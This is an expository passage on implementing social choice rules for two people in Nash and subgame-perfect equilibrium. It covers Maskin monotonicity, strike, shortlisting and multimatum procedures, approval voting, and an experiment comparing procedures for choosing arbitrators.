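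Maskin's mechanism for choosing among four fuels can fail outside the states it was designed for. Ann chooses Top or Bottom, Bob chooses Left or Right, and the authority gets the fuel it wants in both of the states it considers possible. If both consumers ranked gas first and oil second, Top and Left would be an equilibrium that produced oil, because Ann could change the outcome only to nuclear and Bob only to coal. The mechanism works because the authority knows that this case cannot arise.

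### More than anonymity

The theorem does not assume anonymity, and it excludes many rules that are far from anonymous. One such rule selects Ann's favourite unless Bob ranks it last, in which case it selects her second choice. This rule is efficient and gives Bob very little protection, but no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium for all rankings.

The theorem applies even when there are only two options. The rule "build the workshop unless both prefer the orchard" is anonymous and efficient. When only Ann wants the workshop, her equilibrium message must prevent Bob from getting the orchard, and when only Bob wants it, his message must do the same to Ann. If both send these messages when both want the orchard, they get the workshop. Neither can get the orchard by changing only their own message, so this inefficient outcome is an equilibrium.

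Giving up efficiency does not let people share power much more. Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *The Implementability of Liberalism*, considers rules that give each person the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. When all preferences are possible, a mechanism can implement such a rule in Nash equilibrium only if there are at least three people and enough outcomes.

### Why a third person helps

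Any rule that a mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium, for any number of people, must satisfy a condition called Maskin monotonicity. If the rule selects an outcome and people's preferences then change, it must still select that outcome unless someone now prefers an alternative that they previously liked no better.

The proof is that if a pair of messages is an equilibrium, neither Ann nor Bob can get an outcome they like better by changing only their own message. If their preferences change but the outcome doesn't fall relative to any alternative in either person's ranking, this is still true, so the messages are still an equilibrium.

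The rule that protects Bob from his last choice violates the condition. Suppose Ann ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and Bob ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. The rule picks *b*, because Bob ranks Ann's favourite last. If Bob's ranking changes to *b*, *a*, *c*, then *b* is still his favourite, but the rule now picks *a*.

Rules that look for a compromise often fail in the same way. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, score each outcome for each person by the share of all outcomes that the person likes no better than that one. Their rule picks the outcome whose lower score is highest. Suppose Ann and Bob must place a bus stop on a road one kilometre long. Ann wants it at the start, Bob wants it at the end, and each prefers a closer stop to a more distant one. The rule puts it in the middle, where both scores are ½. If Bob moves to the middle of the road, he wants the stop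 exactly there, but the rule moves it to a third of the way along, where both scores are ⅔. The rule violates monotonicity because it no longer picks the middle, even though the middle has not fallen in either person's ranking.

If people may be indifferent between outcomes, monotonicity also conflicts with full Pareto efficiency, not just the weak efficiency in the theorem. Suppose a rule selects the orchard when Ann prefers the workshop and Bob prefers the orchard. If Bob becomes indifferent between the two and nothing else changes, the orchard has not fallen in either person's ranking, so a monotonic rule must still select it. This is inefficient because the workshop is now better for Ann and no worse for Bob. Maskin and Sjöström use this argument, which works for any number of people, to show that no monotonic rule is always Pareto efficient when every preference, including indifference,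 is possible.

With three or more people, monotonicity is nearly enough for implementation. Maskin proved that a mechanism exists if the rule also satisfies "no veto power", which means that it selects any outcome that all but one person rank first. Ann, Bob and Carol each report everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number from 1 to 3. The outcome depends on how far they agree:

- If all three give the same preferences and the same outcome, and the rule selects that outcome for those preferences, they get it.
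- If exactly one person dissents from such an agreement, the dissenter gets the outcome they ask for, but only if the other two have reported that the dissenter likes it no better than the agreed one. Otherwise the agreed outcome stands.
- In all other cases, the three numbers together determine whose choice wins, and each person could have made themselves the winner by sending a different number.

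Honest agreement is an equilibrium because a dissenter can only get something they like no better. False agreement on a wrong outcome is not an equilibrium because, by monotonicity, someone truly prefers another outcome that the false report ranks no higher for them than the agreed one, and that person can ask for it and get it. When people disagree, at least two of them could get their favourites by dissenting further or changing their numbers. The disagreement can therefore be an equilibrium only if they already rank the outcome first, in which case the no-veto-power condition ensures that the rule selects it.

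All this depends on identifying the dissenter. If Carol contradicts Ann and Bob, the mechanism can treat her as the one who departed from the agreement. If Ann and Bob are the only participants and they contradict each other, either might be lying. The outcome must therefore not reward Bob for lying if Ann's report is true, or Ann for lying if Bob's is true. Suppose the rule gives Ann the workshop if her report is true, although Bob ranks that outcome last, and gives Bob the orchard if his report is true, although Ann ranks that outcome last. Any outcome other than the workshop would then reward Bob, and any outcome other than the orchard would reward Ann, so no outcome meets both requirements.

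Larger groups also face limits. Their mechanisms can implement the rule that selects every weakly efficient outcome, but that rule doesn't determine which of those outcomes people will end up with. Maskin and Sjöström show that, for groups of any size, a Nash-implementable rule is dictatorial if it always picks a single outcome, at least three outcomes are possible results, and all strict rankings can occur. With two options and an odd number of voters, however, majority rule picks a single winner and a mechanism can implement it.

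### When some preferences cannot occur

The theorem's proof uses particular rankings, including one in which Ann and Bob share a favourite outcome. That case never arises when two selfish people divide money, because each wants all of it. Getting nothing is also the worst result for both, so a mechanism can deter lies by threatening to leave both with nothing, even if it can't tell who lied.

Maskin and Sjöström describe a mechanism for two people, Ann and Bob, who divide several goods and always want more. It implements any monotonic rule that always gives each person something. Each person reports both people's preferences and proposes a division. If the reports match and the rule selects the proposed division, they get it. If the reports differ only about Ann's preferences, Ann gets the bundle she asks for, provided that, by Bob's account of her tastes, she likes it no better than her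 share of his proposed division. Bob then gets nothing. The same holds in reverse if the reports differ only about Bob's preferences. In all other cases, both get nothing.

Some of these rules are efficient, anonymous and resolute. Suppose Ann and Bob inherit 12 litres of wine and 12 litres of olive oil, and the rule gives each 12 litres in total, in whatever mix makes the division efficient. If both would want more of each good as they became richer, exactly one such division is efficient. Ann might get 8 litres of wine and 4 of oil, and Bob the reverse. They would swap bundles if they swapped tastes. The rule belongs to a family that Maskin and Sjöström describe, in which the division must lie on a fixed line that trades one good off against the other.

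The threat to pour the wine away no longer deters lying if Ann and Bob can renegotiate after their reports clash, because they will share the wine instead. Maskin and Sjöström warn that renegotiation can make implementation significantly harder when there are only two people.

### Nash's solution is not Nash implementable

Dividing money is harder when the rule must respond to people's attitudes to risk. Vartiainen (2006), in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, considers two people who share a cake and can use lotteries. Each person's utility can be any continuous function that rises with their own share. He proves that any bargaining solution that is efficient, symmetric in Nash's sense and implementable in Nash equilibrium must include Nash's division among those it selects.

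For example, if Ann cares only about her average winnings and Bob has square-root utility, Nash's solution gives Ann $66.67 of the $100 and Bob $33.33. If we scale their utilities so that each equals 1 at this division, they add up to less than 2 at every other division.

Now suppose Ann and Bob liked the other divisions more. Wherever Ann gets more than $66.67, her utility is higher by just enough to make the total exactly 2, and the same is true of Bob's wherever he gets more than $33.33. The possible utility pairs now form a triangle that is symmetric between the two people, so efficiency and symmetry require the pair (1, 1), which Nash's division provides. Going back to their real preferences only makes other divisions less attractive, so Nash's division doesn't fall in either person's ranking, and monotonicity requires the solution to keep selecting it. This proof uses monotonicity where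 Nash's own proof used independence of irrelevant alternatives.

But Nash's solution is not monotonic. Suppose Ann and Bob both care only about average winnings, so Nash's solution gives each of them $50. Bob then becomes cautious, and his utility becomes the square root of his share. Caution makes lotteries less attractive, so any lottery he previously liked no better than a certain $50 is still no better to him. The equal division has not fallen in either person's ranking, yet Nash's solution now gives Ann $66.67.

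Any solution that always settles on one pair of utilities would therefore have to be Nash's, which no mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium. A solution can avoid this problem by allowing several divisions. Vartiainen finds the smallest efficient and symmetric solution that a mechanism can implement. It contains every efficient division that both people like at least as much as a fair coin toss for the whole cake. Ann values that toss as much as $50 for certain, and Bob, who is cautious, values it as much as $25, so the solution allows any division that gives Ann between $50 and $75. Nash's division, the Kalai–Smorodinsky division and the equal split all qualify. The solution guarantees efficiency but doesn't determine how Ann and Bob split the remaining $25.

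Vartiainen's symmetry condition also differs from anonymity. An arbitrator could always split the money equally without asking any questions. This rule is anonymous, and it is efficient if neither person likes risk. But it fails Vartiainen's condition, which requires equal utilities whenever the set of utility pairs is symmetric. In the earlier example of a divided dollar, a change of utilities left that set symmetric, but the utilities from the equal split went from (½, ½) to (¼, ¾). If both people like risk, they would rather toss a coin for all the money, so the equal split is not efficient for every pair of utility functions that Vartiainen allows.

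### Continuous mechanisms

Mechanisms that deter lies by destroying everything after a slight mismatch are discontinuous, because a tiny change in a report can change the outcome completely. Echenique and Núñez study two-person mechanisms without such jumps. The outcomes lie along an interval, like the positions of the bus stop, and must vary continuously with the messages. The message sets must be compact, so that the set of outcomes each person can reach includes its limits. Preferences must be continuous, but a person's favourite point can be anywhere, and they may like several separate places. Under these conditions, any Pareto efficient rule that such a mechanism implements in Nash equilibrium is dictatorial.

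Their proof follows Maskin's but has to allow for continuous preferences. These cannot rank one point first and a distant point second, because the points next to the favourite must be nearly as good. However, if neither person can reach a point *x*, continuity ensures that neither can reach the points close to it. Both might then have preferences with a small peak at *x* and otherwise prefer to be as near as possible to the current outcome. They would be in equilibrium, although both would rather have *x*. So for each point, at least one of them can always reach it.

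The last part of the proof considers the case in which Ann likes *x* best and Bob likes it least. If Ann can reach *x* whatever message Bob sends, the equilibrium outcome must be *x*. Since Bob likes *x* least, he must be unable to move away from it, so Ann has a message that forces *x* whatever he does. If Bob could force some other point *y*, sending both messages together would have to produce both *x* and *y*, which is impossible. So only one of them can force an outcome.

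### Chance, unwanted equilibria and taking turns

Lotteries can weaken the theorem because, if Ann and Bob judge them by expected utility, some rankings of them cannot occur. Suppose each names a use for the plot and a coin toss decides whose to build. Whatever Bob names, Ann does best to name her true favourite, since her choice has a half chance of being picked. The same holds for Bob, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. The procedure is anonymous and always efficient ex post, but it can be inefficient ex ante, as the last section showed.

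A planner can also settle for *virtual implementation*, which requires the mechanism to produce the desired outcome only with probability close to 1. *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting* (2015) uses this approach and places no restrictions on preferences, but the outcomes are only almost efficient.

The same paper states Hurwicz and Schmeidler's result with the premise that an equilibrium always exists without anyone choosing at random. The proof needs this premise to show that Ann and Bob cannot each have power over different outcomes. Suppose they each show heads or tails, and they build the workshop if the coins match and the orchard if they don't. When they disagree about which to build, there is no equilibrium without random choice, but there is one in which each picks a side at random with equal chances. This works like a fair coin toss. But the same random play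 is also an equilibrium when both want the workshop, since neither can improve the odds alone, and half the time they get the orchard.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to ignore equilibria that nobody would plausibly play. Suppose the rule is "build the workshop unless both prefer the orchard", and Ann and Bob each vote for one of the two. When both want the orchard, both voting for the workshop is an equilibrium, because neither can change the outcome alone. But a person who wants the orchard never loses by voting for it and sometimes gains, so voting for the workshop is a dominated strategy. If people avoid dominated strategies, the vote implements the rule. The rule is anonymous, efficient and resolute, though it favours the workshop. According to Maskin and Sjöström, excluding dominated strategies makes almost any ordinal rule implementable, although their most general results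 cover three or more people.

Letting Ann and Bob talk would also help. The theorem assumes that they know each other's preferences, so if both want the workshop, they are unlikely to remain stuck with a shed. If they could change their answers together, the arbitrator's original mechanism would have no inefficient equilibrium on the plot. They might still fail to agree on a choice among the workshop, the orchard and the garage.

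Taking turns has a similar effect without requiring Ann and Bob to coordinate. Suppose Ann votes first and Bob sees her vote. When both want the orchard, Ann knows that Bob will follow if she votes for it, so she does. The bad equilibrium required each to expect the other to vote for the workshop, but in a subgame-perfect equilibrium Ann cannot expect Bob to do that once she has voted for the orchard. Vartiainen notes that practically any bargaining solution can be implemented in subgame-perfect equilibrium if the sequence of moves can be complicated enough. He finds this a little frustrating, because a test that nearly every solution passes does little to distinguish them. A more useful question is whether a *simple* procedure can work, such as striking options from a list, as in *A solution to the two-person implementation problem*, or the exchange of offers that Echenique and Núñez call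 a multimatum.

### The price of a symmetric procedure

The impossibility proof is shorter if the mechanism must also be symmetric. When Ann and Bob share an outcome and have interchangeable moves, each can always reach any outcome that the other can always reach. Avoiding bad equilibria requires someone who can always reach the workshop and someone who can always reach the orchard. By symmetry, Ann and Bob can then each always reach either one, so there is no equilibrium when Ann's favourite is the workshop and Bob's is the orchard.

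Symmetry also restricts what a mechanism can do when fewer rankings are possible. Korpela strengthened Maskin's condition to cover this case, and Dönmez reports that the stronger version, *permutation monotonicity*, is necessary for implementation by a procedurally fair mechanism. The case of two people with a common outcome shows why. If Ann and Bob exchange preferences, they can also exchange messages, and the result is an equilibrium with the same outcome. A rule that selects the workshop must therefore still select it if it has fallen neither from Ann's old ranking to Bob's new one nor from Bob's old ranking to Ann's new one.

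Anonymity follows whenever the exchanged preferences are possible. This is consistent with Azrieli and Jain's finding that symmetric mechanisms can implement many discriminatory rules, because full implementation, unlike theirs, counts every equilibrium. The symmetric auction that added $20 to any bid from "Ann" had a second equilibrium in which Bob called himself "Ann" and got the bonus, so it does not fully implement a rule that favours Ann.

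A symmetric procedure is still possible in some cases where the obvious mechanism is asymmetric. Maskin's table gave Ann and Bob different moves, but his energy authority didn't need to. It could let both choose from all four:

| | Bob: Top | Bob: Bottom | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann: Top** | coal | coal | oil | coal |
| **Ann: Bottom** | coal | coal | nuclear | gas |
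| **Ann: Left** | oil | nuclear | coal | coal |
| **Ann: Right** | coal | gas | coal | coal |

Swapping the two messages never changes the fuel. In state 1, the only equilibrium without random play is Top for Ann and Left for Bob, which yields oil, as the authority wants. In state 2, it is Bottom for Ann and Right for Bob, which yields gas, again as the authority wants. Ann and Bob take on different roles because their tastes differ, not because the rules assign the roles. This mechanism needs a larger table, and it still depends on only two states being possible.

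Requiring equal opportunities in equilibrium also has a drawback, because it rules out Dönmez's anonymous implementation of the full set of efficient outcomes. If Ann ranks the workshop first and Bob ranks it last, the workshop is efficient, but an equilibrium with equal opportunities can produce it only if neither of them can reach any other outcome. Their strategies therefore remain an equilibrium if both come to rank the workshop last, when it is no longer efficient.

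The rule that selects every efficient outcome thus fails even though Dönmez ignores equilibria with unequal opportunities. It also fails under the milder no-envy condition of Barlo and colleagues. Bob likes the workshop least, so he would envy Ann's set if it contained anything else.

Equal opportunities and efficiency are compatible when the parties have enough in common. In another of Dönmez's examples there are three options and two possible states:

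| | Ann's ranking | Bob's ranking | Efficient outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *a* and *b* |
| State 2 | *b*, *c*, *a* | *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* and *c* |

Ann and Bob agree on the worst option in every state. In state 1, both would choose *a* over *c* and *b* over *c*, so each efficient outcome is the best option for both of them in some shared set. The same is true in state 2. Dönmez gives a symmetric mechanism, with four messages per person, whose equal-opportunity equilibria produce exactly the efficient outcomes. In state 1, either *a* or *b* can result, so Ann and Bob still have to settle whose favourite to choose.

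## Mechanisms that give two people an efficient compromise

Suppose Ann and Bob each strike one option from a list of three, at the same time, and a lottery with equal chances picks from whatever remains. Ann ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c* and Bob ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. These are the possible results:

| | Bob strikes *a* | Bob strikes *b* | Bob strikes *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann strikes *a*** | *b* or *c* | *c* | *b* |
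| **Ann strikes *b*** | *c* | *a* or *c* | *a* |
| **Ann strikes *c*** | *b* | *a* | *a* or *b* |

The mechanism is symmetric, because swapping Ann's and Bob's strikes never changes the result. It has exactly two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, Ann strikes *b*, Bob strikes *c* and *a* wins. In the other, Ann strikes *c*, Bob strikes *a* and *b* wins. Both outcomes are efficient, and neither is *c*, which an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule would have to choose for these rankings.

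### Why strikes lead to efficient outcomes

*A solution to the two-person implementation problem* proposes such strike mechanisms for lists of any length. Kirneva and Núñez (2021) extend them to committees of three or more in *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*. Their proof of efficiency also works for two people.

After Ann strikes her options, Bob does best to strike the ones he likes least among the rest, so in equilibrium they never strike the same option. Together they have one strike fewer than there are options, so exactly one option survives, and each person has struck only options they like less than the survivor. No other option can be better for both, because one of them must have struck it and would have done better to strike the survivor instead.

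The mechanism avoids the two-person impossibility theorem because it can use a lottery as a threat, and not every ranking of lotteries is possible. The lottery never takes place in equilibrium. The proof's only assumption about risk is that people prefer a lottery that shifts probability towards options they like better.

Two people can have the same number of strikes and leave exactly one option only if the number of options is odd. *A theoretical procedure to resolve a conflict between two people* (Laslier, Núñez and Sanver, 2020) gives the example of 17 outcomes and 8 strikes each. With an even number, one person needs an extra strike. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob have one strike each on a list of four options. Ann ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and Bob ranks them *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*. If she strikes *d* and he strikes *c*, neither gains by changing, and a lottery chooses between *a*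 and *b* although both prefer *a*. Two strikes each could leave no options. With only two options, whoever has the single strike is a dictator.

The limit extends beyond strike mechanisms. *A solution to the two-person implementation problem* proves that, under mild conditions on how people might rank lotteries, if an efficient rule can be implemented in Nash equilibrium, some strike mechanism can implement it. If the number of options is even, the two people must have unequal numbers of strikes, and the person with more does better when their rankings are exactly opposed, so no such rule is anonymous.

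### Which equilibrium they reach

An option can win if it is efficient and neither person ranks it among their worst *v*, where *v* is the number of strikes each has. Suppose Ann and Bob have one strike each, and Ann ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* from best to worst. If Bob ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, only the compromise *b* can win. If he ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, either *a* or *b* can win, and the result depends on what Ann and Bob expect each other to do.

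If Ann and Bob each try to get their own favourite, Ann strikes *b*, Bob strikes *a*, and they get *c*. Suppose that each values their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and *c* at 0. In the only equilibrium that treats the two alike, each strikes the other's favourite with probability 1/3, so *c* wins with probability 1/9. Each has an expected payoff of about 0.67, compared with 0.75 from a coin toss between *a* and *b*. The efficiency theorem does not cover this equilibrium because both people choose at random.

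Anonymity thus holds for the mechanism and for the set of possible winners, but not within each efficient equilibrium. When Ann strikes *b* and Bob strikes *c*, Ann could get *b* by changing her strike, but Bob could not get it by changing his. Bob would rather have *b*, so he envies her position, and the equilibrium fails the no-envy condition of Barlo and colleagues.

Ann and Bob also need to coordinate when they rank the options the same way. If both rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and both strike *c*, a lottery chooses between *a* and *b*. To be sure of *a*, one of them has to strike *b* and the other *c*.

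### Approving options

In approval voting, each person approves as many options as they like. If both approve any of the same options, a lottery picks among those. Otherwise it picks among all the options that either approved. *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting* adapts this procedure for two people and requires symmetry between them for fairness.

Plain approval voting has inefficient equilibria. In the paper's example, four options have these values:

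| Option | Ann | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If Ann approves options 1 and 4 and Bob approves 2 and 4, option 4 wins. Both prefer option 3 to option 4, but neither gains by approving it alone, because only shared approvals count.

The remedy is for the mechanism to ignore the overlap with a small probability δ and instead pick at random from all the options that either person approved. Ann now gains by approving option 3 even if Bob doesn't, because it raises the average value of the combined list for her from 0.56 to 0.64. Once she has approved it, Bob does best to approve it too and drop option 4. Occasional errors in recording approvals would give people the same incentive, so the small probability need not be deliberate.

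The modified mechanism relaxes the requirement of exact efficiency. In every equilibrium without random play, its result is efficient to within δ, meaning that no other option would give both people more than δ extra. The same approach cannot work for three or more people, so this is one of the few problems in the field that are easier to solve for two.

With the options *a*, *b* and *c*, the only equilibrium outcome if neither player randomizes is a coin toss between *a* and *b*. Ann approves only *a* and Bob approves only *b*, because if either also approved the other's favourite, that option would almost certainly be chosen. Unlike the equilibria under strikes, this one treats Ann and Bob symmetrically, but only before the coin toss, which gives one of them their favourite.

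The outcome of approval voting also depends on how much people like a compromise, though nobody has to state a utility. Rules based only on rankings cannot take this into account. In the earlier choice, *a* is worth 1 to Ann and nothing to Bob, *b* is worth the reverse, and *d* is worth the same to both. If *d* is worth 0.7, approving it raises the average value of the approved options, so both approve it and it almost always wins. If *d* is worth 0.4, approving it lowers the average, so neither approves it and the result is a coin toss between *a* and *b*.

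The mechanism doesn't always find the best lottery. If two options are worth 1 and 0.6 to Ann and nothing to Bob, and two others are worth 1 and 0.6 to Bob and nothing to Ann, the equilibrium result is a lottery over all four, worth 0.4 to each person. A coin toss between their two favourites would be worth 0.5 to each. Ann and Bob could get close to that if the mechanism let them approve lotteries as well as single options.

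When Ann and Bob divide $100 and every option divides the full amount, each gets $50 on average in every equilibrium. This is true of every symmetric mechanism, because one person's gain is always the other's loss. But if the options also include divisions that waste money, each can get anywhere from about $39 to $61 in equilibrium. Ann can approve some wasteful divisions that are bad for Bob, so that he would do worse by failing to agree than by accepting $39.

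### Taking turns

Letting people move in sequence relaxes two premises, because the mechanism is no longer simultaneous and subgame perfection replaces Nash equilibrium. The procedure is usually asymmetric, because somebody has to go first.

Some arbitrations use alternate strikes, in which the parties take turns removing names from a list until one remains. Suppose Ann ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* from best to worst, Bob ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, and Ann goes first. If each strikes their least favourite remaining option, going first is a disadvantage, because Ann strikes *c*, Bob strikes *a* and *b* wins. If they think ahead, going first is an advantage, because Ann strikes *b*, Bob strikes *c* and *a* wins.

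In Nejat Anbarci's 1993 procedure, the two parties take turns proposing an option, which the other can accept or veto. A veto removes the option from the list, and if only one option remains, it wins. Suppose Ann prefers *a*, Bob prefers *b*, both rank *c* last, and Ann goes first. If she proposes *a*, Bob vetoes it and proposes *b*, which she accepts because only *c* would remain otherwise. She does better to propose *c*. Bob vetoes it, and Ann then gets *a* by accepting it if he proposes it or by vetoing *b* if he proposes that.

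Bob would get *b* by going first, but this advantage is limited. According to Echenique and Núñez, the procedure always selects a compromise as defined by the bus-stop rule, where each person's score is now the number of options they rank below the result. There are at most two compromises, here *a* and *b*. The procedure may take many rounds if the list is long. Salvador Barberà and Danilo Coelho (2022) designed three games that also always select a compromise, but use shortlists and last at most four stages.

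de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, look for something shorter still. In their shortlisting procedure, one party names just over half the candidates, such as three out of five, and the other party picks one of them. The first party's best plan is to find the candidate they like best among the other's top three and list that person with the other's two least favourite candidates.

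Shortlisting always produces an efficient result that is at least as good for each party as their own middle-ranked candidate. It implements the only rule that guarantees this in two stages whichever party goes first. But it gives the first mover a larger advantage than Anbarci's procedure does. Suppose Ann ranks five candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and Bob ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*, *e*. The only compromise is *b*, her second choice and his first. Under shortlisting, Ann can list *a*, *d* and *e*, and Bob will pick *a*, his third choice. Tossing a coin for the first move makes the procedure symmetric before the toss.

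### Choosing an arbitrator in the laboratory

Major arbitration agencies use a simultaneous procedure called veto-rank. With five candidates, each party strikes two and ranks the other three. The winner is the candidate with the best combined rank among those neither party struck, and a lottery breaks ties. If both parties are honest, the winner is efficient and no worse for either party than their middle-ranked candidate.

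Honest play is not always an equilibrium. If the rankings are *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*, *e*, honest play gives a tie between *a* and *b*, so the first party gains by striking *b*. If the second party likewise strikes *a*, they end up with a candidate both like less. De Clippel and colleagues prove that no simultaneous mechanism can guarantee both of the properties they want if it must always produce a sure outcome, or if it may use lotteries but must have a single equilibrium result for each pair of utilities. Equal strikes avoid this result by using lotteries as a threat and allowing more than one equilibrium winner.

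They then compared veto-rank (70 students) with shortlisting (88 students) in an experiment. Each student played 40 rounds with changing partners. The five options paid a student $1, $0.75, $0.50, $0.25 and nothing, from first choice to last. The first party always ranked the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, while the second party's ranking changed every ten rounds. The table shows how often the result was inefficient or gave someone an option they ranked below their middle one.

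| Second party's ranking | Veto-rank | Shortlisting | Random play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *e*, *d*, *c*, *b*, *a* | 27% | 18% | 80% |
| *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*, *e* | 9% | 3% | 60% |
| *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*, *e* | 12% | 11% | 40% |
| *e*, *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* | 21% | 10% | 60% |

Shortlisting did significantly better for every pair of rankings except the third. Under veto-rank, between 26% and 50% of choices were honest, depending on the rankings. Bad results under veto-rank became slightly more common for the last three pairs of rankings when students faced them later in the session, so experience did not solve the problem. But shortlisting raised two students' combined earnings by only about three to five cents per round, out of a possible $1.75 or less.

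The third pair of rankings shows a weakness of shortlisting. Both parties rank *b* second, which makes it an obvious compromise, but a selfish first mover lists *a*, *d* and *e*. Some second movers responded by choosing *d* or *e*, which cost both parties money. All but one of the inefficient results arose in this way. Many first movers seem to have anticipated this reaction, because 42% of them included *b*. The second pair has no such compromise, and second movers rarely punished the first mover in that case, even though a selfish first mover makes the same kind of list. Responders in the ultimatum games of Bolton and colleagues made the same distinction.

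Nobody was using shortlisting in practice when the experiment took place. De Clippel and colleagues suggest that its unequal roles may be one reason, but a coin toss could assign the roles, and parties using alternate strikes already toss one. They also suggest that agencies may believe the parties are honest, or may not have thought of shortlisting.

*Two Person Bargaining Mechanisms* reports a later experiment with a similar design. Shortlisting was again highly efficient, but first movers seemed to gain an advantage as they became more experienced. A mechanism in which both people struck options simultaneously in a block was less efficient. This result is a reason for caution about strike mechanisms, because their theory assumes that people don't waste their strikes.

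### The multimatum

With a continuous range of options, the advantage of going first can disappear. In the multimatum, as Echenique and Núñez define it, Ann proposes a set of outcomes. Bob either picks one of them or proposes another set, at least as large, from which Ann must choose.

In the bus stop example, Ann is at the start of the kilometre of road and Bob is at the end. If Ann offers the first 400 metres, Bob's best choice there is the 400-metre point, but he can reject the offer and propose the last 400 metres, from which Ann will pick the 600-metre point. Offering less than half the road only lets Bob do the same in return. If she offers the first 500 metres, Bob can do no better than the 500-metre point by rejecting, so he accepts and picks it.

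The general argument uses the compromise rule's scores, where a person's score for an outcome is the share of all outcomes they like no better than that one. Bob will pick an outcome from Ann's set only if he likes nothing else in the set better, so the set's size is at most his score for that outcome. If Ann tries to leave him with a low score, her set must be small, and he can reply with an equally small set that leaves her with the same low score. Her best plan is therefore to make the lower of the two scores as high as possible.

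The multimatum still works when Bob moves to the middle of the road, which shifts the compromise to a third of the way along.

- If Ann goes first, she offers the first third and the last third of the road. Bob likes the two inner ends of this set equally, and in equilibrium he picks the one nearer to Ann. If he rejected her offer, he would have to propose two thirds of the road, and the best he could do is to offer everything beyond the first third, from which she would pick the same point.
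- If Bob goes first, he offers everything beyond the first third, and Ann picks the nearest point. If she rejected his offer, she would have to propose two thirds of the road, and no set of that size would make him pick a point closer to her.

Echenique and Núñez prove that the subgame-perfect outcomes of the multimatum are exactly the compromises. The mechanism is not symmetric, but the rule it implements is anonymous, because the compromise depends on the two people's scores and not on which person has which score. It therefore doesn't matter who goes first.

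This holds even if there is more than one compromise. If Ann prefers the ends of the road and Bob prefers the middle, the points a quarter and three quarters of the way along are both compromises, and each person likes the two equally. On the earlier list, by contrast, Ann and Bob disagreed about the two compromises, *a* and *b*. On the road, both people must have the same score at a compromise, because otherwise a small move would raise the lower score. All compromises share the same lower score, so each person gets that score at all of them. The theorem therefore requires that, near any compromise, each person can find something slightly better for themselves.

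### If they can pay each other

Money allows a similar result with only two options. Ju (2012), in *Efficiency and compromise*, gives an example in which Ann and Bob could stand for the two players. Option A is worth 100 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and option B is worth nothing to Ann and 10 to Bob. The mechanism has three stages:

1. Both make a bid. The higher bidder pays that bid to the other and becomes the proposer, with a random draw to break a tie.
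2. The proposer offers a payment for the right to choose the option.
3. The other either accepts the payment or makes a higher counteroffer, which buys the right to choose.

In equilibrium both bid 23. If Ann becomes the proposer, she offers 4, Bob accepts, and she chooses A. She ends up with 100 − 23 − 4 = 73 and he ends up with 2 + 23 + 4 = 29. If Bob becomes the proposer, he offers just under 50, and Ann counters with 50 and chooses A. She ends up with 100 + 23 − 50 = 73, and he again gets 29.

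Each person therefore receives the average value of the two options to them, 50 for Ann and 6 for Bob, plus half of the remaining gain of 46. Here the whole procedure is symmetric, because the bids determine who proposes. Unlike the multimatum, it requires both people to value money in the same units and to have enough of it.

### Who writes the list

Strikes, shortlists and the multimatum all compare people by counting or measuring the options, so their results depend on which options are listed. Suppose Ann ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c*, Bob ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, and each has one strike, so *b* wins. Ann then adds two variants of *a*, which she ranks above *b* and Bob ranks below it. Each now has two strikes. Ann strikes *b* and *c*, Bob strikes the two versions of *a* he dislikes most, and the third version wins.

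Laslier and colleagues recommend that an adjudicator list every possible outcome, including anything that either party has in mind. This stops the adjudicator from leaving out an inconvenient option, but it also lets both parties pad the list.

A continuous range has the same problem in another form. We could measure the road by its length or by the number of houses along it. If three quarters of the houses are spread evenly along the first half of the road and the rest along the second half, measuring by houses instead of length moves the compromise between Ann at the start and Bob at the end from the middle to a third of the way along. Echenique and Núñez prove that, by choosing the measure, one can make any efficient outcome a compromise unless it gives somebody their favourite. The measure therefore has to come from outside the parties' dispute, such as from a convention that both accepted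 beforehand.

Even a natural measure can favour one person. When Bob moved to the middle of the road, the compromise was twice as far from Ann as from him. The stretch of road closer to Bob than the site extends in both directions from his house, while Ann's extends in only one, so the same distance lowers his score more than hers. In another of Echenique and Núñez's examples, two people choose a site on a map, and the site is about 1.4 times as far from the person who lives at the edge as from the person who lives in the interior.

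The rule can also penalise generosity. Suppose two people divide a dollar, and each dislikes having less than the other and, to some extent, having more. If both still want more money when they are ahead, the one who dislikes being ahead more strongly gets less than half. The rule is anonymous, since the two people would swap shares if they swapped preferences, but many people would hesitate to call this result fair.

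Echenique and Núñez present the common measure as a pragmatic choice that extends the familiar practice of judging an allocation by how many people get their first, second or third choice. They do not claim that it solves the ethical problem of comparing two people's welfare.

### When Ann misjudges Bob

All these equilibria assume that Ann and Bob know each other's preferences. Arbitration is a favourable case for this assumption, according to de Clippel and colleagues, because the parties are often a union and an employer with a long relationship, and the agency sends both the same information about the candidates. Yet in their records of real New Jersey cases from 1985 to 1996, unions and employers often struck the same names. This suggests that the two sides disliked some of the same candidates, but we would also expect it if neither could predict whom the other would strike.

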